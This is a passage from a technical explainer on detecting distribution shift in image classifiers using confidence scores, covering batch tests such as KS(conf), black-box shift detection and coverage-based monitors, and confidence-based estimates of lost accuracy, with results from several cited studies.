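| 3 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The largest gap is 0.50, at the fourth score. Four of the five scores (80%) are 0.30 or lower, but the operator would expect 30%.

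Whether this is unusual depends on the batch size. For a false-alarm rate of α, KS(conf) raises an alarm if the gap exceeds approximately

√(−0.5 ln(α/2) / m)

At α = 0.05, the threshold for a batch of 5 images (m = 5) is about 0.61, so a gap of 0.50 does not trigger an alarm. For 100 images, the threshold is about 0.136, and the same gap would far exceed it. The exact thresholds, 0.563 and 0.134, lead to the same decisions.

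The method's thresholds are the same for every classifier, so an operator can change the false-alarm rate without new data. It also uses only the order of the scores, so poor calibration does not affect the result.

The threshold in the formula shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the batch size, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many images.

### When average confidence stays level or rises

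Sun and Lampert compared KS(conf) with the mean test on batches of 1,000 images, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tried a two-sided mean test, which raises an alarm if the average is unusually low or high. The detection rates are averages over the five networks.

| Images in the batch | KS(conf) | Mean test | Two-sided mean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten unseen animal classes, mixed | 100% | 99% | 97% |
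| video frames | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| bats only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| blue whales only | 100% | 0% | 43% |
| bobcats only | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| seals only | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| sheep only | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| one ImageNet photograph, repeated | 100% | 40% | 96% |

All three tests detected the five animals that the table leaves out. KS(conf) therefore detected every case, while the mean test completely missed four of the ten unseen animals.

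Bobcats raised the networks' confidence, as described above, so the one-sided test, which looks for low averages, could not detect them. Seals must have raised it too, because the two-sided test detected them every time and the one-sided test never did. An operator should therefore watch for any change in the distribution of confidence, including a rise.

A two-sided mean test can still miss a shift, because a distribution can change while its average stays the same. Suppose the mapped scores in a batch are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Their average is 0.5, the same as on normal images. But none are below 0.25, where the operator would expect a quarter of them, so the gap between the observed and expected fractions is about 0.25. With 100 images, that is well above the threshold.

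The repeated photograph simulates a frozen camera or connection. Each copy looks normal, so no test of single images can detect the fault. In KS(conf), every mapped score equals the same number u, and the gap is the larger of u and 1 − u, which is at least 0.5. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold for 30 images is 0.29, so the test always raises an alarm. The mean test raises one only if the repeated photograph gets a low confidence score.

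When average confidence fell, as it did for the mixed animals, the mean test was usually slightly better than KS(conf) at the same batch size. KS(conf) is still the safer choice for an operator who cannot predict which kind of change will occur, because it can detect more kinds.

### How many images does it take?

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tests needed batches of at least 50 to 100 images for reliable detection on the video frames and 1,000 to 5,000 on the mixed animals. KS(conf) needed 50 to 1,000 for a single kind of animal. The mixture was probably harder because confidence rose on some animals and fell on others, which partly cancelled out.

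Sun and Lampert also simulated camera faults by altering the ImageNet test images. For each fault, they looked for the smallest batch size at which KS(conf) flagged all of 10,000 batches. Three of the five networks show the range:

| Fault | MobileNet25 | ResNet50 | NASNetAlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| slight blur | 3,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| moderate blur | 100 | 50 | 300 |
| moderate noise | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
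| 1% of pixels stuck at black or white | 1,000 | 300 | 5,000 |
| brightness reduced to a fifth | 300 | 300 | 10,000 |
| red and blue swapped | 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| camera upside down | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| slight noise | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| left and right swapped | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |

*(Blur filters with σ = 1 and 2; noise with a standard deviation of 20 for moderate and 5 for slight, on a scale of 0 to 255.)*

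Most of these faults were harder to detect from the confidence scores of NASNetAlarge, the most accurate network, than from those of the other networks. Sun and Lampert warn that a network's labels can become less accurate even when its confidence stays steady.

A worse fault can be harder to detect. When 60% of the pixels were black or white, NASNetAlarge's confidence scores changed so much that 30 images were enough to detect the fault. At 80%, the scores were closer to normal, and detection took 1,000 images.

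Batches also reveal faults that barely lower confidence. When 60% of the pixels were damaged, thresholding ResNet50's confidence on single images had an AUROC of 0.60, slightly better than chance. KS(conf) needed only 50 such images to detect the damage, because the shape of the confidence distribution had changed much more than its overall level.

With a very large batch, the test detects any difference in the score distribution, including differences no operator would care about. Its thresholds also assume that the reference collection is much larger than the batch. If it isn't, chance irregularities in the reference scores can cause false alarms.

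### Testing the probability of every class

KS(conf) does not depend on which class receives the confidence. Suppose the woodland classifier is always right and always 90% confident, and the share of pictures showing deer rises from a third to nine tenths. The distribution of confidence does not change, so KS(conf) detects nothing. But the share of pictures assigned a low probability of deer falls from two thirds to a tenth, a difference of 0.57.

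Black-box shift detection (BBSD) uses this additional information. Rabanser and colleagues credit the idea to Lipton and colleagues, who proved that checking for a change in the classifier's outputs is enough to detect label shift, provided the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. A confusion matrix records how often each true class receives each label. It is invertible if no class's pattern of labels can be reproduced by combining those of other classes. For example, if the classifier gave foxes and badgers the same mix of labels, its outputs would not change when badgers replaced foxes.

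Rabanser and colleagues recommend running a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the softmax probability of each class. One test compares the deer probabilities in the new batch with those on normal images, and the others do the same for foxes and badgers. Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With three classes and a permitted rate of 5%, each test gets a rate of about 1.7%.

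Even with 1,000 classes, the correction less than doubles the threshold for the gap. Each test gets a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, which raises the threshold from about 0.13 to about 0.23 with 100 images and a large reference collection.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier. The simulated shifts included noise, rotation, zoom, and the removal of images from one class, at several strengths and in several combinations. They compared the softmax probabilities with other ways of reducing an image to a few numbers. The figures below are the average detection rates over all the simulated shifts, with tests set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

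| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all softmax probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| predicted labels only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| main directions of variation in the pixels | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |

The softmax probabilities did best at every batch size, which is useful for operators because the classifier already computes them. They also detected many shifts that changed the appearance of the images, even though the original theory has no guarantee for such shifts.

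The averages combine very easy and very hard cases. With 1,000 images, the softmax tests detected 97% of the strongest geometric changes, but only 40% of cases where images from one class were missing and 10% of cases with the mildest noise.

#### When only some of the images change

Detection also depended on how much of the batch had changed:

| Share of images changed | 100 images | 1,000 images |
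|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% |

A shift is harder to detect when the batch also contains unchanged images. If only a share δ of the images comes from a new distribution, the largest gap between the score distributions is δ times what it would be if all of them did. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many images, so a shift that affects 10% of images takes about 100 times as many to detect as one that affects all of them. A new species that appears in a few pictures a week could therefore go undetected for a long time.

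Rabanser and colleagues suggest that single-image detectors may be better suited to such cases. But those detectors are weak too when the new classes resemble the known ones.

#### Detected shifts that do no harm

A batch test can detect a real shift that does not reduce the classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They trained a classifier on views from one half of the turn and tested it on views from the other half. The batch tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

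"Failing Loudly" (Rabanser et al., 2019) found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers usually treat as random samples of the same data. The training set's sixes lean slightly further to the right than the test set's. An alarm from a batch test therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is failing, but it is a reason to label a few images and check them.

#### A 2026 repeat of the benchmark

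*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated part of this benchmark with three tests that use raw pixels or projections of them. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every shift that changed both the images and the class mix on MNIST, but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10. Rabanser and colleagues' softmax tests had detected all such shifts on both datasets at the same batch size. The classifier's outputs therefore seem most useful on photographs, where pixel values vary widely even without a shift.

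### Counting the images above a threshold

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) proposes a way to monitor the distribution of confidence with less computation. It defines coverage as the share of images whose confidence reaches a given threshold, so coverage falls when the classifier's confidence falls. The confidence score is one minus the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

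The method first sets ten thresholds on a large collection of normal images, for target coverages spread between 10% and 100%. For each threshold it computes a lower bound on the true coverage. If a share ĉ of m normal images reaches the threshold, the bound is the smallest b that satisfies

P(at most mĉ of m images reach the threshold, if the true coverage is b) ≤ 1 − δ

If the true coverage were below b, the probability of a count higher than the observed one would be below δ. For example, if 8,000 of 10,000 normal images reach a threshold and δ is 0.01, then b is about 0.79, so the true coverage is very unlikely to be lower than 0.79.

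The monitor then measures coverage in each new window, their term for a batch of recent images. It adds up the shortfalls wherever coverage is at or below the bound, and divides by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, this might look as follows:

| Bound | Coverage in the new window | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The violation score is 0.25/3, or about 0.08. A t-test then decides whether the score is significantly above zero.

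The bound alone does not guarantee a low rate of false alarms, because it applies to coverage over all normal images, and coverage in a small window varies much more. If the true coverage is 0.50, coverage in a window of 50 normal images has a standard deviation of 0.07, so it will often fall below the bound by chance. The t-test also treats the ten results for each image as independent observations, although they are closely related. Setting the alarm level from the violation scores of many normal windows, as the mean test does, would be safer.

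The method also misses shifts that raise confidence at every level, because it is designed to count only shortfalls in coverage. Coverage rises too in that case, so the score stays at zero. A population of bobcats could cause such a shift.

#### Cost and results

Once the method has its ten thresholds and bounds, it no longer needs the normal images. In a simulation by Bar-Shalom and colleagues with a million reference images, their method took 0.0005 seconds per window, while black-box shift detection took 95 seconds because it reprocessed the reference scores of every class for each window. Sorting those scores once and storing the result, as KS(conf) already does, should be much faster.

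The tests used ImageNet images with noise, rotation, zoom and other changes, including some adversarial ones. The table gives the average AUROC for telling shifted windows from normal ones. ViT-T is a small vision transformer.

| Network | Method | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | coverage | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50 | all softmax probabilities | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
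| ResNet50 | average confidence | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| ViT-T | coverage | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ViT-T | all softmax probabilities | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| ViT-T | average confidence | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Coverage had its largest advantage in small windows. With 1,000 classes, black-box shift detection needs a large gap in at least one class, and a small window contains few images of any class. In larger windows, the advantage disappeared or reversed. When the researchers zoomed out slightly, which lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, coverage had a higher AUROC for 50 images (0.81 against 0.61) but a lower one for 200 (0.76 against 0.91).

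Average confidence failed to detect the shift to ImageNet-O, which contains photographs from outside the ImageNet classes. Even with 1,000 images, its AUROC on ResNet50 was 0.42, while both of the other methods reached 1.00. In an example window of these images, coverage was normal at the lowest threshold but far too low at the middle ones. The window therefore had too few highly confident predictions but no excess of very unconfident ones, a change that averaging can easily hide.

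### Shifts that leave the outputs almost unchanged

Recent comparisons confirm that batches help detect shift, but also show that a classifier's outputs are sometimes the wrong thing to test. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. For single images, the MSP had an AUROC of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 83% at a detection rate of 95%. Batch tests on the network's features generally improved as the batch grew from 16 to 64 images, and one test detected most shifted batches even with 16 images.

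Almansour and Tonguz point out that a batch test also can't run until enough images have arrived. A woodland camera that takes 50 pictures a day needs 20 days to fill a batch of 1,000. Small batches shorten the wait, but black-box shift detection can be very weak on them. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) compared black-box shift detection with tests based on disagreement between models. They used CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17, which has tissue slides from different hospitals. The classifiers lose accuracy on both. The table shows detection rates for tests set to a 10% false-alarm rate.

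| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black-box shift detection | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Detectron | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10.1, black-box shift detection raised alarms about as often as it would on normal images. With ten classes and 50 images, it should detect only changes in the softmax probabilities larger than roughly 0.23, and the change on CIFAR-10.1 was evidently smaller.

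D3M, Nguyen and colleagues' method, gives the classifier a final layer that can produce many slightly different sets of predictions. For each batch, it records the largest share of images on which any of these sets disagrees with the classifier's labels, and it raises an alarm if this share is unusually high for a normal batch. Detectron does something similar by training further networks on each new batch, which requires the original training data and much more computation. Both methods gain sensitivity by looking for images near the boundaries between classes, where small changes in the network would alter the label. Neither method works on a classifier that returns only its scores.

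#### Outputs and features in medical images

The type of shift matters as much as the batch size. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared black-box shift detection with tests on image features from several networks, some of them trained on unlabelled images. The feature tests compared two sets of images using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is large if images resemble others in their own set more than they resemble those in the other set.

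Black-box shift detection was clearly better at detecting a change in how common a disease was, a form of label shift that directly changes how often the classifier predicts the disease. But it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of male and female patients in chest X-rays. A classifier trained to find pneumonia will probably produce similar scores for men and women, so a change in their proportions can leave its outputs almost unchanged. When the mix of mammography scanners changed, black-box shift detection detected 25% of the shifts in batches of 250 examinations, while nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%.

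Roschewitz and colleagues found that the results of feature tests depended heavily on which network supplied the features. They also cite an earlier comparison on retinal images by Koch and colleagues, in which feature tests did worse than black-box shift detection.

They therefore recommend running both kinds of test, with a Bonferroni correction for the additional one. If the combined test raises an alarm, a further procedure tries to identify the type of shift:

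1. Estimate the new class mix from the classifier's outputs.
2. Resample the normal images so that their class mix matches this estimate.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, attribute the shift to the class mix alone.
4. If the features still differ, the appearance of the images has changed. Compare the outputs as well. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that the class mix has also changed.

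Suppose the woodland monitor raises an alarm in winter, and the classifier's outputs suggest that 90% of the pictures now show deer. The operator resamples the normal pictures so that 90% of them show deer. If the features of this sample match those of the winter pictures, deer have simply become more common. If they don't match, snow or a camera fault may have caused the alarm.

The weak point is the estimate of the class mix, which assumes that each class still looks the same. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the images can affect the outputs much as a change in the class mix does. If a fogged lens makes foxes look like badgers, the procedure will overestimate the number of badgers and resample the normal pictures to match the wrong class mix.

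## Can confidence show how much accuracy has been lost?

When a batch test raises an alarm, the operator must decide how to respond. Some detected shifts do no harm, as with the turntable photographs, and retraining after every alarm would waste effort. But if accuracy has fallen, each day of delay adds wrong labels to the records. The operator therefore needs to estimate the new accuracy and judge whether the project can tolerate the loss.

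Three simple estimators use confidence scores, and two of them also need some labelled normal images. Suppose the operator of the woodland camera has ten labelled normal images, and the classifier got eight of them right. The lens then fogs up, and ten new images arrive without labels.

| Images | Confidence scores | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.62 | 0.89 | 80% |
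| fogged | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.57, 0.42 | 0.77 | unknown |

**Average confidence** treats each score as the probability that the label is right:

estimated accuracy = average confidence on the new images

Here the estimate is 77%.

**Difference of confidences** starts from the known accuracy and subtracts the fall in confidence. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed it because networks are often over-confident even on familiar images:

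estimated accuracy = accuracy on normal images − (average confidence on normal images − average confidence on new images)

This gives 0.80 − (0.89 − 0.77) = 0.68, or 68%.

**Average thresholded confidence** comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It first picks a threshold t on the labelled images so that

share of normal images with confidence below t = error rate on normal images

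The classifier got two of the ten normal images wrong, so two scores must lie below the threshold. Any value between 0.75 and 0.85 works, such as 0.80. The estimated accuracy is then the share of new images that reach the threshold, which is five out of ten, or 50%.

The two normal images below the threshold need not be the two that the classifier got wrong. Only the numbers have to match.

If a biologist later labelled the fogged images and found six of the predictions correct, average confidence would have overestimated accuracy by 17 points and the difference of confidences by 8, while thresholded confidence would have underestimated it by 10. Ten images are far too few to rank the methods, but the example shows how much their estimates can differ on the same scores.

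### What each estimate assumes

Average confidence is right if the classifier is calibrated on the new images. With s for the confidence score, and sums over all its possible values,

average confidence = Σ s · P(confidence = s)
= Σ P(label is right | confidence = s) · P(confidence = s) = P(label is right)

The second line replaces s with the probability that the label is right, because the two are equal when the classifier is calibrated. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that average confidence is therefore an unbiased estimate of accuracy. It may be too high or too low in one batch, but its errors average out over many batches. They also prove that it converges to the true accuracy as the number of images grows. For m independent images, its standard deviation is at most 0.5/√m, or about 0.02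 for 500 images.

The difficult condition is calibration on the *new* images, since calibration tends to decay under shift, as described above. Without it, the errors of the three estimators (estimate minus true accuracy) are as follows:

| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| average confidence | over-confidence on the new images |
| difference of confidences | over-confidence on the new images minus over-confidence on the normal ones |
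| thresholded confidence | share of new images above t with wrong labels minus share below t with right labels |

The difference of confidences is therefore exact if the classifier's over-confidence stays the same after the shift. If the classifier is calibrated on normal images, the method gives the same estimate as average confidence. Kivimäki and colleagues state that it can be more accurate than average confidence only if the classifier's over-confidence or under-confidence grows after the shift. The formula gives a looser condition, because the method is already more accurate when the new over-confidence is more than half the old one.

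Thresholded confidence is exact if mistakes with confidence above the threshold t are as common as correct labels with confidence below it. Choosing t makes them equally common on normal images, but they may not stay that way when the images change. Garg and colleagues prove that they do in a simple model with two features, one that determines the class and one that only tends to accompany it. For example, a woodland classifier might recognise foxes partly by their shape and partly by the darkness of the picture. If foxes start to visit by day, its accuracy falls, and in the model the estimate falls by the same amount. But if the informative feature also becomes weaker, as a fox's shape might in fog, the estimate can be too high.

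Average confidence always overestimates accuracy on images from new classes. If a classifier with three known classes receives only images of otters, which are not among them, its accuracy is zero, but the estimate can't fall below one third, the lowest possible MSP.

### How much the estimate can vary by chance

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets more labels right in some batches than in others. Kivimäki and colleagues calculate a confidence interval by treating each label as a biased coin toss, whose chance of success is the confidence score. If the tosses are independent, the number of correct labels follows a Poisson binomial distribution, a version of the binomial in which each toss can have a different probability. Its variance is

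s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂) + … + s_m(1 − s_m)

If a classifier labels 400 images, 300 with a confidence of 0.95 and 100 with 0.60, the expected number of correct labels is 345, for an estimated accuracy of 86.3%. The variance is 300 × 0.0475 + 100 × 0.24 = 38.25, so the standard deviation is about 6.2 images, or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 83% to 89%.

In simulations with calibrated scores and batches of 100 to 500, roughly 95% of such intervals contained the batch's true accuracy. The intervals that the monitoring software NannyML used at the time were much too wide. (Two of the four researchers work for the company behind it.)

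These intervals account only for sampling error. If the classifier is over-confident by ten points, a larger batch narrows the interval, but the estimate is still about ten points off.

### Calibration error and estimation error

In the same simulations, average confidence estimated accuracy better than thresholded confidence, which increasingly underestimated it as the shift grew. The simulated shift moved some scores from the top of the range to the middle and bottom, and lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. With these score distributions, the threshold works out at about 0.80, and thresholding gives an estimate of about 81% after the shift. This is too low because thresholding counts an image whose confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.50 as misclassified, even though its label still has an even chance of being correct.

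Kivimäki and colleagues then tested classifiers whose calibration was not guaranteed. They trained seven kinds of classifier, none of them neural networks, on artificial data with two features and two classes. They calibrated each one on unshifted data, then made difficult points more common and estimated accuracy on 1,000 batches of 500 points. The table shows five of the classifiers on the harder of two tasks, in which the true boundary between the classes consists of two circles. The last three columns give the mean absolute error in percentage points under the strongest shift.

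| Classifier | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.0% → 87.0% | 0.4% → 0.8% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| random forest | 90.6% → 84.4% | 1.1% → 4.1% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| nearest neighbours | 91.3% → 85.5% | 1.1% → 3.4% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 13.9 |
| naive Bayes | 80.1% → 51.8% | 0.4% → 16.2% | 15.4 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
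| logistic regression | 80.1% → 51.8% | 0.1% → 27.2% | 26.8 | 26.7 | 43.9 |

Logistic regression had the lowest calibration error before the shift and the highest after it. It can only draw a straight boundary, which cannot separate the circles. Its accuracy always matched the share of the more common class, so it had evidently learned to give every point the same label. A constant confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated while that label is right 80% of the time, but it stays at 0.80 when the class proportions change. Average confidence therefore missed nearly all of the 28-point loss in accuracy. Low calibration error on normal data is no evidence that average confidence will fall when accuracy does.

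Across all seven classifiers and all degrees of shift, calibration error and the error of average confidence had a correlation of 0.98 on the easier task and 0.99 on the harder one. This is partly because of how the two measures are defined. Calibration error averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, while in the error of average confidence, positive and negative gaps can cancel. The error of average confidence therefore cannot exceed calibration error, apart from chance variation between batches.

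The difference between average confidence and accuracy can be much smaller than the calibration error. Before calibration, naive Bayes had a calibration error of 21.4% on the unshifted data, but its average confidence differed from its accuracy by only 2.1 points, because overconfidence on some predictions offset underconfidence on others. Under the strongest shift, the two no longer cancelled out, and the difference rose to 27.2 points.

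### Errors on shifted photographs

Image classifiers can become much more poorly calibrated than the better classifiers in that table. The CIFAR-10 networks that Kalita and Singh tested were over-confident by 0.38 on average under image noise, so average confidence would have overestimated their accuracy by 38 points. In the earlier example, where noise lowers a network's accuracy to 45%, average confidence gives an estimate of 83% and the difference of confidences gives 79%.

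Most shifts are less extreme. Guillory and colleagues tested 12 ImageNet networks on several naturally shifted collections, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. An operator who assumed that accuracy had not changed would have been wrong by 23 percentage points on average. Estimating accuracy from average confidence reduced the error to 9.2 points, and using the difference of confidences reduced it to 7.2. A third version, which uses artificially corrupted images with known labels to fit a straight line predicting the loss of accuracy from the fall in confidence, reduced it to 5.0.

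The fitted line did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its creators chose because a classifier got them wrong. The networks lost 87 points of accuracy on it. The line's estimates were off by 38.9 points, and average confidence was off by 47.6.

Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on a wider range of shifts, after temperature scaling on normal images. The table gives each estimator's mean absolute error, in percentage points, for a DenseNet. The last column shows an estimator, described below, that counts disagreements between two networks.

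| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 23.5 |

Thresholded confidence was best in every row, the reverse of its ranking on the artificial data, probably because of differences in calibration. Average confidence does well if scores remain calibrated, as most did in the artificial experiments, while thresholding seems to handle the over-confidence of image networks better.

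In the last row, each class covers several kinds of animal, and the new images show kinds that were missing from training. A woodland classifier would face this if it had learned "deer" from red deer and then had to label muntjac. All the estimators became much less accurate, even though the correct label was still one the classifier could choose.

Kalita and Singh reported similar results in 2026. On six simulated corruptions of CIFAR-10, the mean absolute error in estimating accuracy was 4.9 points for thresholded confidence and 9.1 for average confidence. The networks in this test had calibration errors of at most 0.017 on clean images, and the over-confidence of 0.38 came from a different set. Kalita and Singh also thresholded their own score, which checks whether a prediction survives mild changes to the image, and the error was 12.4 points.

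Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers trained on unbalanced classes. These classifiers tend to be over-confident when they predict a common class and under-confident when they predict a rare one, so a single correction does not work for both. They therefore calibrated separately for each predicted class, which for thresholded confidence means using one threshold per class. They tested this on 197 shifts, including corrupted CIFAR images and photographs of skin lesions from other institutions.

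| Method | Error, one correction for all classes | Error, one per class |
|---|---|---|
| average confidence after temperature scaling | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| difference of confidences | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| thresholded confidence | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| thresholded confidence after temperature scaling | 4.5 | 2.9 |

*(Mean absolute error in percentage points.)*

Using a separate correction for each class helps, but the estimates are still unreliable under label shift. When the test images came only from the two rarest classes, it reduced the average error only from 27.0 points to 21.7, compared with a single correction.

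Accuracy is also the easiest quantity to estimate. Li and colleagues' best combination of methods had an error of 3.1 points when estimating accuracy but 15.8 when estimating sensitivity, the share of each class's images that the classifier labels correctly. An operator who cares mainly about a rare species would need to know the sensitivity for that species.

The acceptable error in an accuracy estimate depends on the decision. Kivimäki and colleagues require at least that the typical error be smaller than the actual change in accuracy. If an operator tolerates a loss of five percentage points, an estimator that is typically wrong by five cannot reliably separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, but it can still detect a loss of 30.

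### Why no estimator works for every shift

Better scores will not fully solve this problem. Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled images alone do not determine a classifier's accuracy, even if the operator knows the old distribution of images and labels perfectly and has unlimited new images.

A small example shows why. Suppose a camera photographs only deer and foxes, in equal numbers. In the pictures, 90% of the deer and 30% of the foxes look tall. The classifier labels tall shapes "deer" and short ones "fox", which makes it right 80% of the time. Tall shapes make up 60% of the pictures. One month their share rises to 84%. Two explanations fit this equally well:

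| Explanation | Calculation | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: 90% of the animals are now deer, and each species looks as it did before. | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 88% |
| Covariate shift: tall shapes are more common, but 75% of them are still deer, and 87.5% of short shapes are still foxes. | 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 | 77% |

Accuracy has risen by eight points if the change is label shift and fallen by three if it is covariate shift. The pictures are the same in both cases, and so are the classifier's logits and features, so no score computed from them can show which has happened. For example, the classifier might have a confidence of 0.75 for tall shapes and 0.875 for short ones, which is calibrated on the old pictures. Its average confidence on the new pictures would then give an estimated accuracy of 77%, which is correct under covariate shift but 11 points too low under label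 shift.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose an operator's assumptions allow two different sets of label probabilities for the same new images. The two sets must differ on some kind of image, and a classifier that gives the disputed label there has a different accuracy under each set. Accuracy is therefore identifiable for every possible classifier only if the assumptions allow just one set of label probabilities. An operator who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier, so Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

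The theorem concerns what any method can guarantee for all classifiers and all shifts. Thresholded confidence can still be off by only two points on natural ImageNet shifts, because those shifts evidently satisfy the method's assumption fairly well. But an operator cannot confirm from unlabelled images that the next shift will satisfy it too.

### Comparing several networks

Other methods estimate accuracy from how often networks agree. The simplest trains a second network on the same data with a different random start, and uses the share of new images that the two label differently as the estimated error rate. If they disagree on 20 of 100 images, the estimated accuracy is 80%. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) credits the idea to Jiang and colleagues, who observed that disagreement closely tracks error on familiar images.

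In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, this estimator usually beat average confidence but not thresholded confidence. It also doubles the compute needed for training and misses mistakes that both networks make. If both label every dog "fox", their predictions match and the estimated error on those images is zero.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, one of the tests in the earlier comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. Detectron is designed to detect only shifts that take a classifier beyond what its training covers. It trains new networks to disagree with the deployed classifier on as many of the new images as possible while keeping the correct labels on the training data. This should be difficult on familiar images, because the training data largely determine their labels, but easier on unfamiliar ones,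 where many labels may fit the training data equally well.

For a new image that the deployed classifier labels "deer", the disagreement loss with K classes is

−(1 / (K − 1)) × (sum of log p_c over all classes c except deer)

With three classes, the loss is about 3.0 if the new network gives deer a probability of 0.90 and the other two classes 0.05 each. It falls to 0.71 if the network gives deer 0.02 and the others 0.49 each. For a batch of m images, Detectron multiplies this loss by 1/(m + 1). This weight is meant to make contradicting the classifier on every image in a batch of ten count for 10/11, less than getting one training image right.

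After the first network, Detectron trains others on the images where no network has yet contradicted the classifier. The test statistic is the share of the new batch on which at least one network contradicts the classifier. Detectron repeats the procedure on normal images that the classifier has not trained on, and raises an alarm if the new batch's share is unusually high by comparison.

Detectron can work with very small batches, but it raises an alarm instead of estimating accuracy. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a shift is "harmful" in the sense of lowering accuracy. Ginsberg and colleagues proved that sufficiently frequent disagreement implies covariate shift, but their theorem doesn't cover accuracy. The deployed classifier may label every muntjac correctly even if another network could have learned to call them foxes.

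### Testing for an acceptable loss

Most shift tests assume there is no shift until the evidence shows one, so an operator with too few images gets no alarm. *Suitability Filter* (2025) instead assumes that accuracy has fallen too far until the evidence shows it hasn't. The developer supplies the classifier's accuracy on labelled test images and the largest acceptable drop. The filter then examines a user's unlabelled images and returns "suitable" only if the drop in accuracy is within that limit with high probability. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive".

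Suppose the test accuracy is 92% and the margin is five points, so the classifier must be at least 87% accurate on the new images. An estimate of 90% with an interval from 86% to 94% would be inconclusive. With more images, the interval might shrink to 88% to 92%, and the result would be "suitable". A small batch therefore tends to give an inconclusive result instead of simply raising no alarm, which is the better default for an operator who is about to use a classifier at a new site. Repeating the test every week requires further corrections, which are part of running a monitor.

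The argument of Garg and colleagues also applies to the filter. The filter's "high probability" holds only if the relationship between the classifier's outputs and its accuracy stays the same on the user's images, and an over-confidence of 0.38 would mean that it has changed.

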